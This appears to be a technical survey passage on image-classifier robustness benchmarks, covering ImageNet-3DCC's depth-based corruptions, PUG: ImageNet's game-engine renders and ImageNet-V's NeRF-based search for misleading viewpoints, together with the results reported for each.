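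Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025), in *FineVision*, searched four open training collections, including their own, for images from 66 benchmarks. They found matches for 1.02% of the images in their own collection and 2.15% to 3.05% in the other three. When models were retrained without the matches, average scores fell by 1.6 points for *FineVision* and by 2.7 to 3.7 points for the others. These drops are larger than any effect of copies on CLIP's ImageNet scores. One likely reason is that the training items in these collections include questions and answers, so a leaked image can come with its answer. Deleting the matches also removes useful practice on similar material, so lost memorisation may not explain the whole drop. Wiedmann and colleagues left the flagged images in the released collection, arguing that a match does not prove contamination.

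All of these methods need access to the training data, which companies often keep private. *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations* (Park, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tests the finished model instead. It uses a diffusion model to redraw a benchmark picture so that the layout stays the same but the correct answer changes, for example by putting a different number on a speed-limit sign. A model that understands the picture should still answer correctly, while one that has memorised the old answer should get it wrong. On the MMStar benchmark, the unmodified LLaVA-v1.5-7B scored 37.78% on the original questions and 69.29% on the redrawn ones. After three rounds of deliberate training on the benchmark, one version scored 54.34% on the originals and 38.18% on the redrawn ones.

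Park and colleagues treat any drop in score from the original to the redrawn questions as a sign of contamination, and this rule caught every contaminated model in their comparison. But the redrawn questions were evidently much easier, since the clean model gained over 31 points on them. A lightly contaminated model could gain less than the clean one and still pass. The method also detects only memorised items, so it would not flag a model trained on ten million sketches if none of them came from ImageNet-Sketch.

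## ImageNet-3DCC: photographs corrupted according to scene depth

ImageNet-3DCC consists of ImageNet validation photographs with blur, fog, noise and other corruptions, most of which take the three-dimensional layout of the scene into account. Kar and colleagues at the Swiss university EPFL released it in May 2022. The corruptions come from a broader collection, 3D Common Corruptions (3DCC), which the group first applied to indoor scenes with full 3D data. Only part of that collection could be applied to ImageNet.

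### What each corruption needs

3DCC has 20 corruptions. Eight need a depth map, which records the distance to the surface at each pixel. Nine need a mesh, a model of the scene's surfaces made of small connected polygons. The other three need only the photograph.

| Needed besides the photograph | Type | Corruptions | In ImageNet-3DCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth map | Depth of field | near focus, far focus | both |
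| Depth map | Camera motion | XY-motion blur, Z-motion blur | both |
| Depth map | Weather | fog 3D | yes |
| Depth map | Video | average bit rate, constant rate factor, bit error | all three |
| Mesh | Lighting | flash, shadow, multi-illumination | flash only |
| Mesh | View changes | field of view, camera roll, camera pitch, view jitter | none |
| Mesh | Semantics | occlusion, scale | none |
| Nothing | Noise | low-light noise, ISO noise, colour quantisation | all three |

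A mesh is necessary when a corruption involves surfaces the photograph doesn't show. To cast a shadow, for instance, the program needs the shape of objects outside the camera's view. For these corruptions, Kar and colleagues place lamps or move the camera in Blender, a 3D modelling program. The occlusion corruption moves the camera until another object, such as a potted plant, hides part of the target. Kar and colleagues used this corruption to test a model that outlines objects in a picture. The model's outlines of a fridge hardly changed until half of it was hidden, while its outlines of a couch got steadily worse. ImageNet-3DCC has no test of this kind.

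For the video corruptions, the program turns one picture into a short clip by moving a virtual camera through the scene. It compresses the clip with the H.265 video standard or damages some of the data, as a bad connection would, and keeps a single frame. The noise corruptions imitate the noise from a camera sensor. Low-light noise darkens the picture before adding grain, and ISO noise keeps the grain from the light fixed while varying the grain from the electronics. Colour quantisation reduces the number of shades.

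### Blur that depends on distance

ImageNet-C's defocus blur softens the whole picture equally. A real lens with a wide aperture keeps one distance sharp and blurs the rest, and the 3DCC version imitates this in four steps:

1. Split the picture into layers by depth.
2. Choose a region to keep in focus, in the near part of the scene for "near focus" and in the far part for "far focus".
3. Work out a blur level for each layer from its distance to the region in focus, using a simple camera model.
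4. Blur the layers and put them back together by alpha blending. Where the front layer has opacity $\alpha$, the pixel's colour is $\alpha$ times the front colour plus $1-\alpha$ times the colour behind it, which keeps the joins soft.

In a photograph of a dog two metres in front of a hedge, near focus blurs the hedge and leaves the dog sharp, and far focus does the opposite. These are very different tests for a classifier, because the labelled object in an ImageNet photograph is often in the foreground, and near focus may then blur only the background.

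Motion blur takes more work, because the program has to reconstruct what a moving camera would have recorded while its shutter was open. It uses the depth map to turn the photograph into a point cloud, a set of coloured points at their positions in space, and then renders the points from several places along a short camera path. When the camera moves sideways by a distance $m$, a point at depth $d$ shifts in the picture by

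$$\Delta u = \frac{f\,m}{d}$$

where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. With $f = 500$ and a movement of 2 cm, a point one metre away shifts by 10 pixels and a point ten metres away by 1.

The new views have gaps, because moving the camera exposes a little of the hedge that the dog hid in the photograph. An inpainting method fills these gaps with plausible content, and combining the views then produces the blur. In XY-motion blur the camera moves parallel to the picture, and in Z-motion blur it moves into or out of the scene. Every such picture contains some inpainted content, so mistakes in the fill are a possible generator artifact, although the gaps should be narrow for short camera movements.

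### Fog

Fog needs a single formula, a standard one in optics:

$$I(x) = R(x)\,t(x) + A\,\bigl(1 - t(x)\bigr), \qquad t(x) = e^{-\beta d(x)}$$

$R(x)$ is the clean colour at pixel $x$, $A$ is the colour of the fog, $d(x)$ is the depth and $t(x)$ is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how thick the fog is. At $\beta = 0.1$ per metre, 61% of the light from an object 5 m away gets through ($e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61$), but only 5% from an object 30 m away ($e^{-3} \approx 0.05$).

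Suppose the object is dark, with a brightness of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the fog has a brightness of 0.9. At 5 m the object's apparent brightness is 0.2 × 0.61 + 0.9 × 0.39, or about 0.47, which is still easy to tell from the fog. At 30 m it is about 0.87, and the object has nearly vanished. The formula assumes that the fog is equally thick everywhere, so it doesn't cover drifting banks of mist.

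### Guessing the depth of an ImageNet photograph

ImageNet photographs come without depth maps or meshes, so Kar and colleagues estimated depth with MiDaS, a neural network that predicts a depth map from a single picture. The lack of meshes explains most of the choice of corruptions. It rules out occlusion, changes of viewpoint and shadows from unseen objects, leaving the eight depth-based corruptions and the three that need no 3D information.

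The twelfth corruption is flash. The original version renders it from a mesh, but a depth map is enough for an approximation because a lamp at the camera's position casts no shadow that the camera can see. The list of twelve appears in the documentation of *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard and collection of robust models run by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues. At five severities each, the twelve corruptions turn the 50,000 validation photographs into three million images.

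Despite the "3D" in the name, depth directly shapes the visible effect of only six of the twelve corruptions: two kinds of focus, two kinds of motion blur, fog and flash. Three video corruptions use depth only to make the clip, and most of their visible damage comes from compression or lost data. The remaining three don't use depth.

Those six corruptions also depend on MiDaS estimating depth correctly. If it gives the dog's ear the same depth as the hedge behind, near focus will blur the ear and leave the rest of the head sharp, which no lens would do. In fog, the light reaching the camera falls exponentially with distance, so the same relative error in depth matters more for distant objects. If MiDaS places an object at 24 m instead of 30 m, 9% of its light gets through instead of 5%, while placing one at 4 m instead of 5 m only raises the figure from 61% to 67%. MiDaS also estimates relative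 distances rather than metres, so $\beta$ has no fixed physical meaning for an ImageNet photograph and has to be set by how foggy the result looks.

Errors in the depth map don't make the label wrong, but they may make some images harder to classify, and a classifier's score combines this effect with that of realistic blur or fog.

### Matching the severity levels to ImageNet-C

Severity 3 in one test set need not be as strong as severity 3 in another. To line up 3DCC with the older corruptions, Kar and colleagues used structural similarity (SSIM), a measure of how much two pictures look alike. It compares small windows of the original, $x$, and the corrupted copy, $y$:

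$$\text{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + c_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + c_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + c_2)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average brightness in the window, $\sigma^2$ is the variance and $\sigma_{xy}$ is the covariance. The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1. If blurring leaves the average brightness unchanged, halves the standard deviation from 0.2 to 0.1 and gives a covariance of 0.018, the score is about 0.036/0.05, or 0.72.

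"3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation" describes how corruption strength was calibrated for its starter dataset of 16,000 indoor pictures from the Taskonomy collection. For corruptions with a counterpart in the older set, such as motion blur, the strength was adjusted until the average SSIM over all images matched the counterpart's at each of the five levels. Corruptions without a counterpart, such as bit error, were strengthened in steps while staying in a similar SSIM range.

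Images with equal SSIM can differ in how hard they are to classify. SSIM is computed over the whole image, so in a photo of a dog, blurring the background can lower it as much as blurring the dog, although blurring the dog is likely to cause more classification errors. A difference between scores on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-3DCC at the same severity therefore reflects both how realistic the corruptions are and which parts of the image they affect.

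### Two checks of realism

Photographs with real corruptions and exact labels are scarce, so Kar and colleagues compared their focus blur with that of Adobe After Effects, a commercial visual effects program. They made 200 near-focus and far-focus images with each method, using scenes from Hypersim, a set of computer-rendered interiors with exact depth. A model's errors on the two versions had a correlation of 0.80. Errors can also correlate because some scenes are hard under any corruption, so they added two controls, ordinary defocus blur and a randomly chosen corruption, shot noise. The model's errors on both controls correlated much less with its errors on the After Effects images.

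"3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation" also tested whether predicted depth maps can stand in for true ones. It applied three corruptions to 1,280 images from Replica, a collection of scanned indoor scenes, once with the true depth and once with depth predicted by MiDaS. The model's errors on the two versions had an overall correlation of 0.79, with 0.90 for near focus, 0.78 for fog and 0.69 for far focus. Predicted depth therefore preserves much of the pattern of errors, but for far focus the errors on one version explain only about half of the variation in the other ($0.69^2 \approx 0.48$).

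Both checks used a model that predicts surface normals (the direction the surface at each pixel faces), not a classifier. Its predictions depend on edges and shading throughout the picture, and its error is averaged over every pixel. A classifier gives one answer for the whole picture, and that answer may stay the same when part of the picture is out of focus. Two versions of a corruption could therefore produce similar errors in surface normals but different rates of misclassification, or the reverse.

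Both checks also used indoor scenes, while many ImageNet photographs show animals outdoors, with fur, grass and branches that make depth hard to estimate. After Effects is also only a simulation, and it was used to check only the two focus corruptions. Hendrycks and colleagues had tested ImageNet-C's blur more directly, with naturally blurry photographs. A similar test for ImageNet-3DCC would need photographs of the same objects taken at different focus settings or in real fog.

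Kar and colleagues also cite their corruptions' lack of overlap with the older ones as an advantage. They measured how closely a model's errors in estimating surface normals under one corruption track its errors under another. The average correlation was 0.32 between pairs of older corruptions, 0.28 between pairs from 3DCC and 0.30 between an older corruption and one from 3DCC. These figures support the view that the new corruptions are varied. They are weak evidence that depth adds a separate kind of difficulty, because the older corruptions differ from each other about as much as they differ from the new ones.

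### Classification results

Kar and colleagues computed the mean corruption error (mCE) of several versions of a standard classification network, each with different robustness training, on ImageNet-3DCC and ImageNet-C. All the versions did much worse on the corrupted photographs than on clean ones. Their ranking was broadly the same on both sets, as the researchers expected, because the two kinds of corruption have a lot in common.

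Some gains on ImageNet-C shrank on ImageNet-3DCC. ANT trains a network on noise chosen to mislead it, while AugMix trains on mixtures of altered copies of each picture. ANT beat AugMix on ImageNet-C, but the two did about equally well on ImageNet-3DCC. Noise makes up 3 of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C and 2 of the 12 in ImageNet-3DCC, nearly the same share, so ANT's smaller advantage probably isn't due only to a different mix of corruptions. Adding DeepAugment to AugMix also helped much more on ImageNet-C than on ImageNet-3DCC. DeepAugment distorts training pictures by passing them through a second network with altered weights.

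The same pattern appears in newer work. In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) identify which of a network's filters change their output least when a picture is corrupted, then replace some of the others with flipped or rearranged copies of these stable filters. The table gives mCE (%) before and after the replacement.

| Network | ImageNet-C before | after | ImageNet-3DCC before | after |
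|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 72.4 | 73.2 | 71.3 |
| trained with AugMix | 72.8 | 68.1 | 70.3 | 68.3 |
| ResNet-50, modern training recipe | 66.5 | 61.5 | 62.3 | 60.9 |
| MobileNetV2, modern training recipe | 86.1 | 78.5 | 81.3 | 76.3 |

On the plain ResNet-50, the method lowers mCE by 4.3 points on ImageNet-C and by 1.9 on ImageNet-3DCC. With the modern recipe, the gains are 5.0 and 1.4. The gap is narrowest for VGG-19, an older network, with gains of 1.9 and 1.7. The gains on ImageNet-3DCC may be smaller because researchers have been developing methods against ImageNet-C since 2019 and have come to favour those that suit its particular corruptions. Croce and colleagues gave this suspicion as a reason for adding ImageNet-3DCC to their leaderboard. It might also be that some of the new corruptions, such as severe low light, destroy information that no change to the filters can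 recover. Scores for each corruption would help to distinguish between these explanations.

The training recipe alone lowers ResNet-50's mCE on ImageNet-3DCC by 10.9 points, far more than the new method does. ResNet-50 results are therefore hard to compare across papers unless you know how each network was trained.

### How far the two sets agree across models

*A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) has the widest comparison, testing several dozen networks on both sets with the same code. The table shows a selection of these networks. The last four were pretrained on a larger dataset and then fine-tuned on ImageNet.

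| Model | Earlier training data | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C mCE | ImageNet-3DCC mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | – | 80.09 | 67.98 | 61.72 |
| EdgeNeXt-S | – | 80.01 | 61.19 | 59.05 |
| CoatNet-0 | – | 78.85 | 60.99 | 67.41 |
| VOLO-D5 | – | 86.07 | 42.94 | 43.35 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21k | 84.37 | 39.71 | 45.27 |
| BEiTv2-L | ImageNet-21k | 87.41 | 28.59 | 33.45 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION, 2 billion images | 86.29 | 48.34 | 49.55 |
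| ViT-H/14 | LAION, 2 billion images, and ImageNet-12k | 87.99 | 35.78 | 38.77 |

Across the 24 models trained only on ImageNet, the mCE columns for ImageNet-C and ImageNet-3DCC have a correlation of 0.96. Much of this must reflect general accuracy, which lowers errors on both sets. Still, a model's mCE on ImageNet-C predicts its mCE on ImageNet-3DCC fairly well. The abstract of *3D Common Corruptions for Object Recognition*, a workshop paper on the ImageNet version, instead emphasizes weaknesses that the older corruptions miss.

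Models with similar scores on ImageNet-C can differ widely on ImageNet-3DCC. EdgeNeXt-S and CoatNet-0 are almost level on ImageNet-C, but CoatNet-0 is more than eight points worse on ImageNet-3DCC. It also does worse there than the smaller CoatNet-nano, at 62.61. Each figure comes from one trained network, so the cause could be a detail of its training as easily as its design.

ImageNet-3DCC is harder than ImageNet-C for some models and easier for others. ResNet-50 classifies 46.4% of the pictures correctly on ImageNet-C and 53.4% on ImageNet-3DCC, while BEiTv2-L classifies 77.8% and 75.0% correctly, respectively. The strongest models have improved more on ImageNet-C than on ImageNet-3DCC.

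Wang and colleagues found that mCE fell roughly in line with increases in parameter count up to about 100 million, and that larger models improved very little beyond that. They also looked at calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. On ImageNet-3DCC, VOLO-D5 makes less than half as many mistakes as AlexNet, but its calibration error is 2.2 times as high, so its confidence is a poorer guide to when it is likely to be wrong.

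### The weight of each corruption in the average

The limits that Kar and colleagues acknowledge include the quality of the 3D data, which they expect to improve as depth prediction does, and the balance between types of corruption. This balance affects how to read every mCE in the tables above. All twelve corruptions count equally, though these weights were not chosen to match how often each corruption occurs in practice. Four of the twelve are blurs, three are video damage, and only fog is weather. A method that lowers the corruption error by 12 points on each of the blurs and changes nothing else lowers the mCE by 4 points, whereas the same improvement on fog alone lowers it by 1.

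ImageNet-C has the same problem, though its fifteen corruptions include three kinds of weather as well as four blurs. Someone choosing a model for a delivery robot would learn more from each model's scores on fog, flash and motion blur than from its mean score. "3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation" describes its list of corruptions as a starter set, and rain and snow are among the obvious omissions.

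### Training on 3D corruptions

The same programs can also alter training pictures. Kar and colleagues took a surface-normal model already trained on the older corruptions and trained it further with depth-of-field blur, motion blur and changed lighting. Its average error, multiplied by 100, fell from 5.94 to 5.42 on 3DCC, from 6.50 to 4.94 on the After Effects images, and from 5.78 to 5.32 on the older corruptions. On a set of ordinary photographs, the error rose slightly, from 23.67 to 24.65 on a different scale, but they caution that results on this set vary widely because its labels are sparse.

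Training on several of 3DCC's corruptions predictably improves results on 3DCC. The After Effects result is better evidence because a different program made the images, although they contain the same near-focus and far-focus blur. The extra computing time is modest. Depth-of-field blur takes 0.87 seconds for a batch of 128 images, compared with 0.54 for ordinary defocus blur. The corruptions in ImageNet-3DCC would no longer be unfamiliar to a classifier trained this way, so comparisons would need to label its score separately.

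### Use since 2022

*RobustBench* has offered ImageNet-3DCC since May 2022, with a sample script that tests 5,000 images per corruption and severity. Its ImageNet corruption leaderboard still ranks models by ImageNet-C, and the newest of the twelve entries dates from April 2022, although its tables for adversarial noise include models from 2024.

In 2026, researchers use ImageNet-3DCC mainly to check methods they have already tested on ImageNet-C. In *Later Is Better*, Cha, Yoon and Lee (2026) studied ways to speed up vision transformers, networks that process a picture as a sequence of patches, by dropping or merging redundant patches. Doing most of this in the later layers, rather than spreading it evenly, raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by 1.17 percentage points. They report that the advantage also held on ImageNet-3DCC, one of eight further tests of shifted images. The robustness averages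 published for PE-core, SigLIP 2 and IronViT do not include ImageNet-3DCC. BEiTv2-L, which has the lowest mCE in Wang and colleagues' comparison (33.45), belongs to an older generation of models.

Wang and colleagues are also concerned that web-trained models have already seen such corruptions. This concern may apply even more to ImageNet-3DCC than to ImageNet-C, since portraits with blurred backgrounds, shaky snapshots and misty landscapes are common on the web.

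Their own figures show little sign of a large advantage of this kind. The ViT-L/14 trained on two billion LAION images has a higher mCE on ImageNet-3DCC than the similar-sized ViT-L/16 trained on ImageNet-21k, a much smaller set of labelled photographs. BEiTv2-L, also trained on ImageNet-21k, beats the LAION-trained ViT-H/14, which has twice as many parameters. But the models differ in training method as well as data, and all were later trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, which may have weakened what the LAION models learned from the web. The comparison is therefore little evidence of how a CLIP model performs zero-shot.

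## PUG: ImageNet and ImageNet-V: objects rendered from 3D models

A photograph shows an object from only one side, which is why ImageNet-3DCC contains no changes of viewpoint. Two research groups instead rendered whole pictures from 3D models. PUG: ImageNet places objects in scenes from a game engine and changes one factor at a time, such as the object's size or the background. ImageNet-V and its successor ImageNet-V+, which is ten times larger, show objects from viewpoints at which a classifier does badly. With rendered pictures, the label and camera position are known exactly, but a classifier may also fail on them because renders look different from photographs.

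### Changing one factor at a time in a game engine

*PUG* (Bordes et al., 2023), short for Photorealistic Unreal Graphics, describes four image sets that a group at Meta made with Unreal Engine, a program for building video games. PUG: ImageNet uses 724 ready-made 3D objects from the online library Sketchfab, covering 151 ImageNet classes, from soccer balls to submarines. The backgrounds are 64 game environments, including a library, a beach, a boxing ring and an ocean floor. A Python script sends the engine a description of the scene and gets a picture back in about a second.

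By default, an object has its normal size and texture and stands on salt flats, the plainest environment. The program varies one factor at a time. Yaw turns the object or camera about the vertical axis, pitch tips it forwards or backwards, and roll tips it sideways.

| Factor | Pictures per object | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 64 | one picture in each environment |
| Camera angle | 18 | six angles each for yaw, pitch and roll |
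| Object angle | 18 | six angles each for yaw, pitch and roll |
| Texture | 9 | its own, or another such as grass, sky, red or black |
| Light | 7 | white and six colours, always in an opera house |
| Size | 6 | from 0.5 to 1.6 times normal |

That makes 122 pictures per object and 88,328 in all. The next table gives top-1 accuracy (%) for some of the models, averaged over each factor's settings.

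| Model | ImageNet | Size | Background | Texture | Camera yaw | Object roll | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.5 | 35.7 | 29.5 | 27.0 | 38.1 | 22.9 | 13.6 |
| BiT (300 million images) | 80.3 | 37.3 | 20.5 | 23.4 | 40.5 | 22.8 | 6.3 |
| Swin-B | 83.6 | 52.9 | 42.0 | 40.1 | 56.0 | 34.2 | 19.1 |
| ViT-Base (ImageNet-21k) | 84.3 | 33.0 | 26.6 | 28.5 | 37.5 | 20.5 | 4.1 |
| ViT-Large | 85.8 | 46.4 | 34.6 | 42.9 | 52.2 | 28.4 | 8.9 |
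| DINOv2 | 84.5 | 43.1 | 30.9 | 35.0 | 45.6 | 28.5 | 6.1 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (LAION, 400 million) | 62.9 | 40.1 | 24.4 | 34.4 | 41.7 | 20.9 | 5.7 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (LAION, 400 million) | 72.8 | 50.6 | 33.0 | 41.1 | 52.3 | 26.4 | 4.3 |

Models with similar ImageNet accuracy can differ widely in accuracy on the renders. ViT-Base is 0.7 points ahead of Swin-B on ImageNet but trails it on every factor, including by 20 points when only the object's size changes. BiT is about a point behind ResNet-50 on ImageNet and nine points behind when the background changes, even though it was trained on 300 million images.

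CLIP ViT-L/14 scores nearly nine points lower than ResNet-50 on ImageNet but beats it on every factor except light. This looks like effective robustness, but it could also be domain contamination, since web collections include game screenshots and pictures of 3D models, and CLIP has probably seen many more renders than ResNet-50 has. But more web data did not reliably help. A CLIP ViT-L/14 trained on two billion LAION images did slightly worse than the version trained on 400 million on every factor except light.

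Bordes and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on any factor. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because their p-values imply that they compared only about nine models. With that few models, a correlation has to exceed 0.67 to be significant, and the correlation for camera roll was 0.61. The differences between individual models are better evidence that ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy on these factors.

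The very low scores for light are hard to interpret. The program varied the light only in the opera house, so those pictures also differ from the salt-flat ones in background. Six of the seven lights are also strongly coloured, so the column tests stage lighting more than dusk or shade.

### Rendered scenes for vision-language models

The same group used the engine to make PUG: SPAR, a set of 43,560 pictures for testing whether vision-language models can identify where things are. The pictures cover ten environments, and most show one or two animals. In one test, the picture has, for example, an elephant on the left and a camel on the right, and the model chooses between the correct caption and one with the animals swapped. Guessing would score 50%. Ten models, several of them CLIP models, scored 53% to 56% on this test, and 47% to 52% when they only had to identify whether a single animal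 was on the left or the right.

In simple scenes set only on the salt flats, the best model picked the right animal from 32 captions 94% of the time, so at least that model could recognise the animals. Its accuracy was 78% over all ten environments, which *PUG* attributes to a lack of robustness to backgrounds. But the captions in the larger test also name the environment, so the model had to choose from 320 captions, which also makes the task harder.

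Training on renders did not solve the problem. The group fine-tuned a CLIP model on about 250,000 rendered pictures whose captions describe positions and attributes. The model's average score on ARO, an existing test of word order and relations, rose from 57.3% to 65.4%, but its accuracy at telling whether a single animal was on the left or right rose only from 49.8% to 50.8%.

### Reconstructing an object from many views

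Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *ViewFool*, wanted a method that would work on real objects as well as on 3D models. They used a neural radiance field (NeRF), a neural network that stores the appearance of one object or scene. Its input is a point in space and a viewing direction. Its output is the colour $c$ at that point and a density $\tau$, which measures how strongly the point blocks light. To compute a pixel, the program follows a line from the camera into the scene and adds up the colours along it:

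$$C = \sum_i T_i\,\bigl(1-e^{-\tau_i\delta_i}\bigr)\,c_i, \qquad T_i = e^{-\sum_{j<i}\tau_j\delta_j}$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the distance from point $i$ to the next one, and $T_i$ is the share of light from point $i$ that gets past everything in front of it. Light fades exponentially, as in the fog formula. Suppose the line meets a red point with $\tau\delta = 0.7$ and then a blue one with $\tau\delta = 3$. Red contributes $1 - e^{-0.7}$, or about 50%. About half the light from behind gets through the red point, so blue contributes 0.50 × 0.95, or about 47%, which makes the pixel purple.

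Training a NeRF requires pictures of the object from many known camera positions. Training adjusts the network until the pixels it computes match those in the pictures. The NeRF can then render the object from new camera positions.

For ImageNet-V, the group took 3D models of 100 objects from the online library BlenderKit, rendered 100 images of each and trained one NeRF per object on those images. The test images are rendered from the NeRFs, and all have a white background. The objects belong to 85 classes, and none is an animal.

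### Searching for viewpoints that fool a classifier

Six numbers describe a viewpoint $v$: three angles for turning the camera and three distances for moving it. The group limited their ranges to keep the object recognisable to people. Within these limits, the search looks for a whole region of bad viewpoints, which it represents as a probability distribution $p$:

$$\max_{p}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{v \sim p}\bigl[L(f(R(v)),\, y)\bigr] + \lambda H(p)$$

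$R(v)$ is the picture that the NeRF renders from $v$, $f$ is the classifier, $y$ is the correct label, and the loss $L$ is high when the classifier gives that label a low probability. The entropy $H(p)$ measures how spread out the distribution is, and $\lambda$ sets how much the spread counts. The search has four steps:

1. Draw 50 viewpoints from the current distribution.
2. Render the object from each, run the classifier and record the loss.
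3. Shift the centre of the distribution towards viewpoints with a high loss, and adjust its width.
4. Repeat 100 times.

If the camera is at a yaw of 0° and views near 20° give a higher loss than views near −20°, the centre moves towards 20°.

The search looks for a region of viewpoints because a single bad angle would be hard to match exactly with a real camera. A single angle's high loss might also come from a flaw in the NeRF, which is less likely for a whole range of angles. Adding the entropy term raised the standard deviation of the yaw from 5° to about 22°.

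Dong and colleagues ran the search against ResNet-50 and rendered 100 pictures per object from the resulting distributions, 10,000 in all. For each object, training the NeRF took about 6.5 hours and the search took 4.5 hours on one graphics card, which explains the small number of objects. That small number also limits the precision of the scores, because the 100 pictures of an object show it from broadly similar angles, so a classifier may get most pictures of a particular teapot wrong.

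Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) introduced ImageNet-V+, a set of 100,000 pictures of 1,000 objects, in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*. They built it from a new collection called IM3D, which has ten synthetic objects for each of 100 ImageNet classes. Classifiers can fail on an object from several separate groups of viewpoints, so they searched for a mixture of clusters instead of the single cluster used for ImageNet-V. They also used a faster type of NeRF. According to an extended version of the paper, *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023), the search takes three minutes per object instead of eight hours.

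### How far accuracy falls

ResNet-50 misclassified 19% of the pictures used to train the NeRFs, 54% of images from random viewpoints within the permitted ranges, and 89% of images from the viewpoints found by the search. Because the search raised the error rate so far above that for random viewpoints, scores on ImageNet-V describe something close to a worst case and don't estimate how often a classifier would fail on a robot's camera.

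The group tested 40 classifiers. Most scored between 70% and 80% on the same objects from ordinary viewpoints, but none reached 50% on ImageNet-V. The best, at 49.85%, was a large transformer (ViT-H) pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images. AugMix and DeepAugment, which help with corrupted photographs, did not do well. On ImageNet-V+, the same kind of ViT-H was again the best of 40, at 29.37%.

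How the classifiers rank depends partly on which one the builders used to find difficult images, as it does with ImageNet-A and ImageNet-D. When Dong and colleagues searched for difficult viewpoints separately for each network, ViT-B/16 had a lower error rate than ResNet-50 (82% versus 89%). But on ImageNet-V+, which uses viewpoints found by searching against ViT-B/16, ViT-B/16 is less accurate than ResNet-50 (11.8% versus 15.7%).

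### Checks with real objects

Dong and colleagues also tried the method on eight real objects. They placed each one on white paper, photographed it 100 times with a phone, trained a NeRF on the photographs and searched for viewpoints that misled ResNet-50. Then they filmed the object from near the worst viewpoint and classified 100 frames of the video.

ResNet-50 was wrong on every frame for a school bus, a keyboard, a shoe and one of two warplanes, and on 81% to 99% of frames for the other warplane, a pineapple and a French loaf. It was never wrong on an orange, which looks much the same from every side. The mistakes often matched those on the renders. For example, ResNet-50 classified the school bus as a harmonica from the bus's worst viewpoint in both the render and the photographs. The search also succeeded on four other objects without the white paper, including a street sign and a traffic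 light outdoors.

This is good evidence that bad viewpoints found with a NeRF are bad in photographs too, but it covers only one network and twelve objects, none of them in ImageNet-V. It does not measure how much lower a classifier scores on renders in general.

Ruan and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 on a mixture of ImageNet photographs and renders from bad viewpoints. Its accuracy rose by 15.5 points on ImageNet-V+ and by 10.8 points on the shared classes of ImageNet-V, whose objects come from another source. The gains were much smaller on frames from Objectron, a collection of videos of everyday objects, where they ranged from 0.5 points for shoes to 5.5 for cameras. On ObjectNet the gain was 1.5 points. Some of the difference is expected, because people seldom film objects from such bad viewpoints. Still, a large improvement on rendered viewpoints may raise accuracy on photographs by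 only a point or two.

ViT-B/16 gained far more from the same training, going from 11.8% to 75.5% on ImageNet-V+. But most ImageNet-V+ pictures probably show objects the network had trained on, because they show IM3D objects and the training used nine of the ten IM3D objects in each class.

### How much of the loss comes from rendering

Bordes and colleagues calculated a ResNet-101's accuracy for each class in PUG: ImageNet to check whether its errors came from the gap between renders and photographs. Only three classes, submarine, shirt and loupe, had no correct predictions. The researchers reasoned that if the network classifies at least one image of a class correctly, its other errors in that class are probably due to the changed factors and not to this gap.

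Requiring only one correct answer sets a very low standard. Locomotives and screens met it with 0.31% accuracy, or one picture in 320. Another 26 classes, including jeeps, street signs and pianos, scored between 0.39% and 10%, while soccer balls scored 100%. Differences this large suggest that some of the 3D objects are poor examples of their class or hard to recognise when rendered. *PUG* warns that the quality of the Sketchfab objects varies significantly.

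The scores for size support the same conclusion. In those pictures, only the object's size changes, while the background stays plain and the object keeps its own texture and default angle. ResNet-50 gets 35.7% of them right, more than 45 points below its ImageNet accuracy. Making an object somewhat larger or smaller is unlikely to explain a drop that large, so much of the loss was probably there before any factor changed. A fairer measure of each factor would use the model's accuracy on the default pictures as the baseline. The set contains these pictures, but the published table averages them with the rest.

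ImageNet-V has less of this problem because its builders picked objects that existing networks classify well from ordinary viewpoints. They also measured how much error the NeRF adds by comparing its renders with renders made directly from the original 3D models. At the worst viewpoint for each object, ResNet-50 misclassified 98% of the NeRF renders and 91% of the direct renders, while ViT-B/16 misclassified 92% and 88%. Without the entropy term, the gap for ViT-B/16 was 14 points instead of 4, so searching for a region of viewpoints reduced the effect of flaws in the NeRF.

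The most useful comparison is in the extended paper by Ruan and colleagues, who tested vision-language models on photographs, IM3D's ordinary renders and ImageNet-V+. BLIP and BLIP-2 are trained to match images with text and to write captions. Figures are zero-shot accuracy (%), except in the last column, which gives the difference in percentage points between the two rendered sets.

| Model | ImageNet | IM3D | ImageNet-V+ | Lost from IM3D to V+ |
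|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 65.1 | 53.4 | 2.5 | 50.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 72.7 | 58.6 | 29.2 | 29.4 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 76.9 | 66.6 | 38.0 | 28.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 82.0 | 76.2 | 48.5 | 27.7 |
| BLIP ViT-B/16 | 70.0 | 70.7 | 40.1 | 30.7 |
| BLIP-2 ViT-L/14 | 73.9 | 76.4 | 50.1 | 26.3 |
| BLIP-2 ViT-G/14 | 77.4 | 83.8 | 57.9 | 25.8 |

CLIP ViT-L/14 scores 5.8 points lower on renders than on photographs, and another 27.7 points lower when the renders show objects from bad viewpoints instead of ordinary ones. The BLIP models do slightly better on renders than on photographs, so rendering does not lower every model's score.

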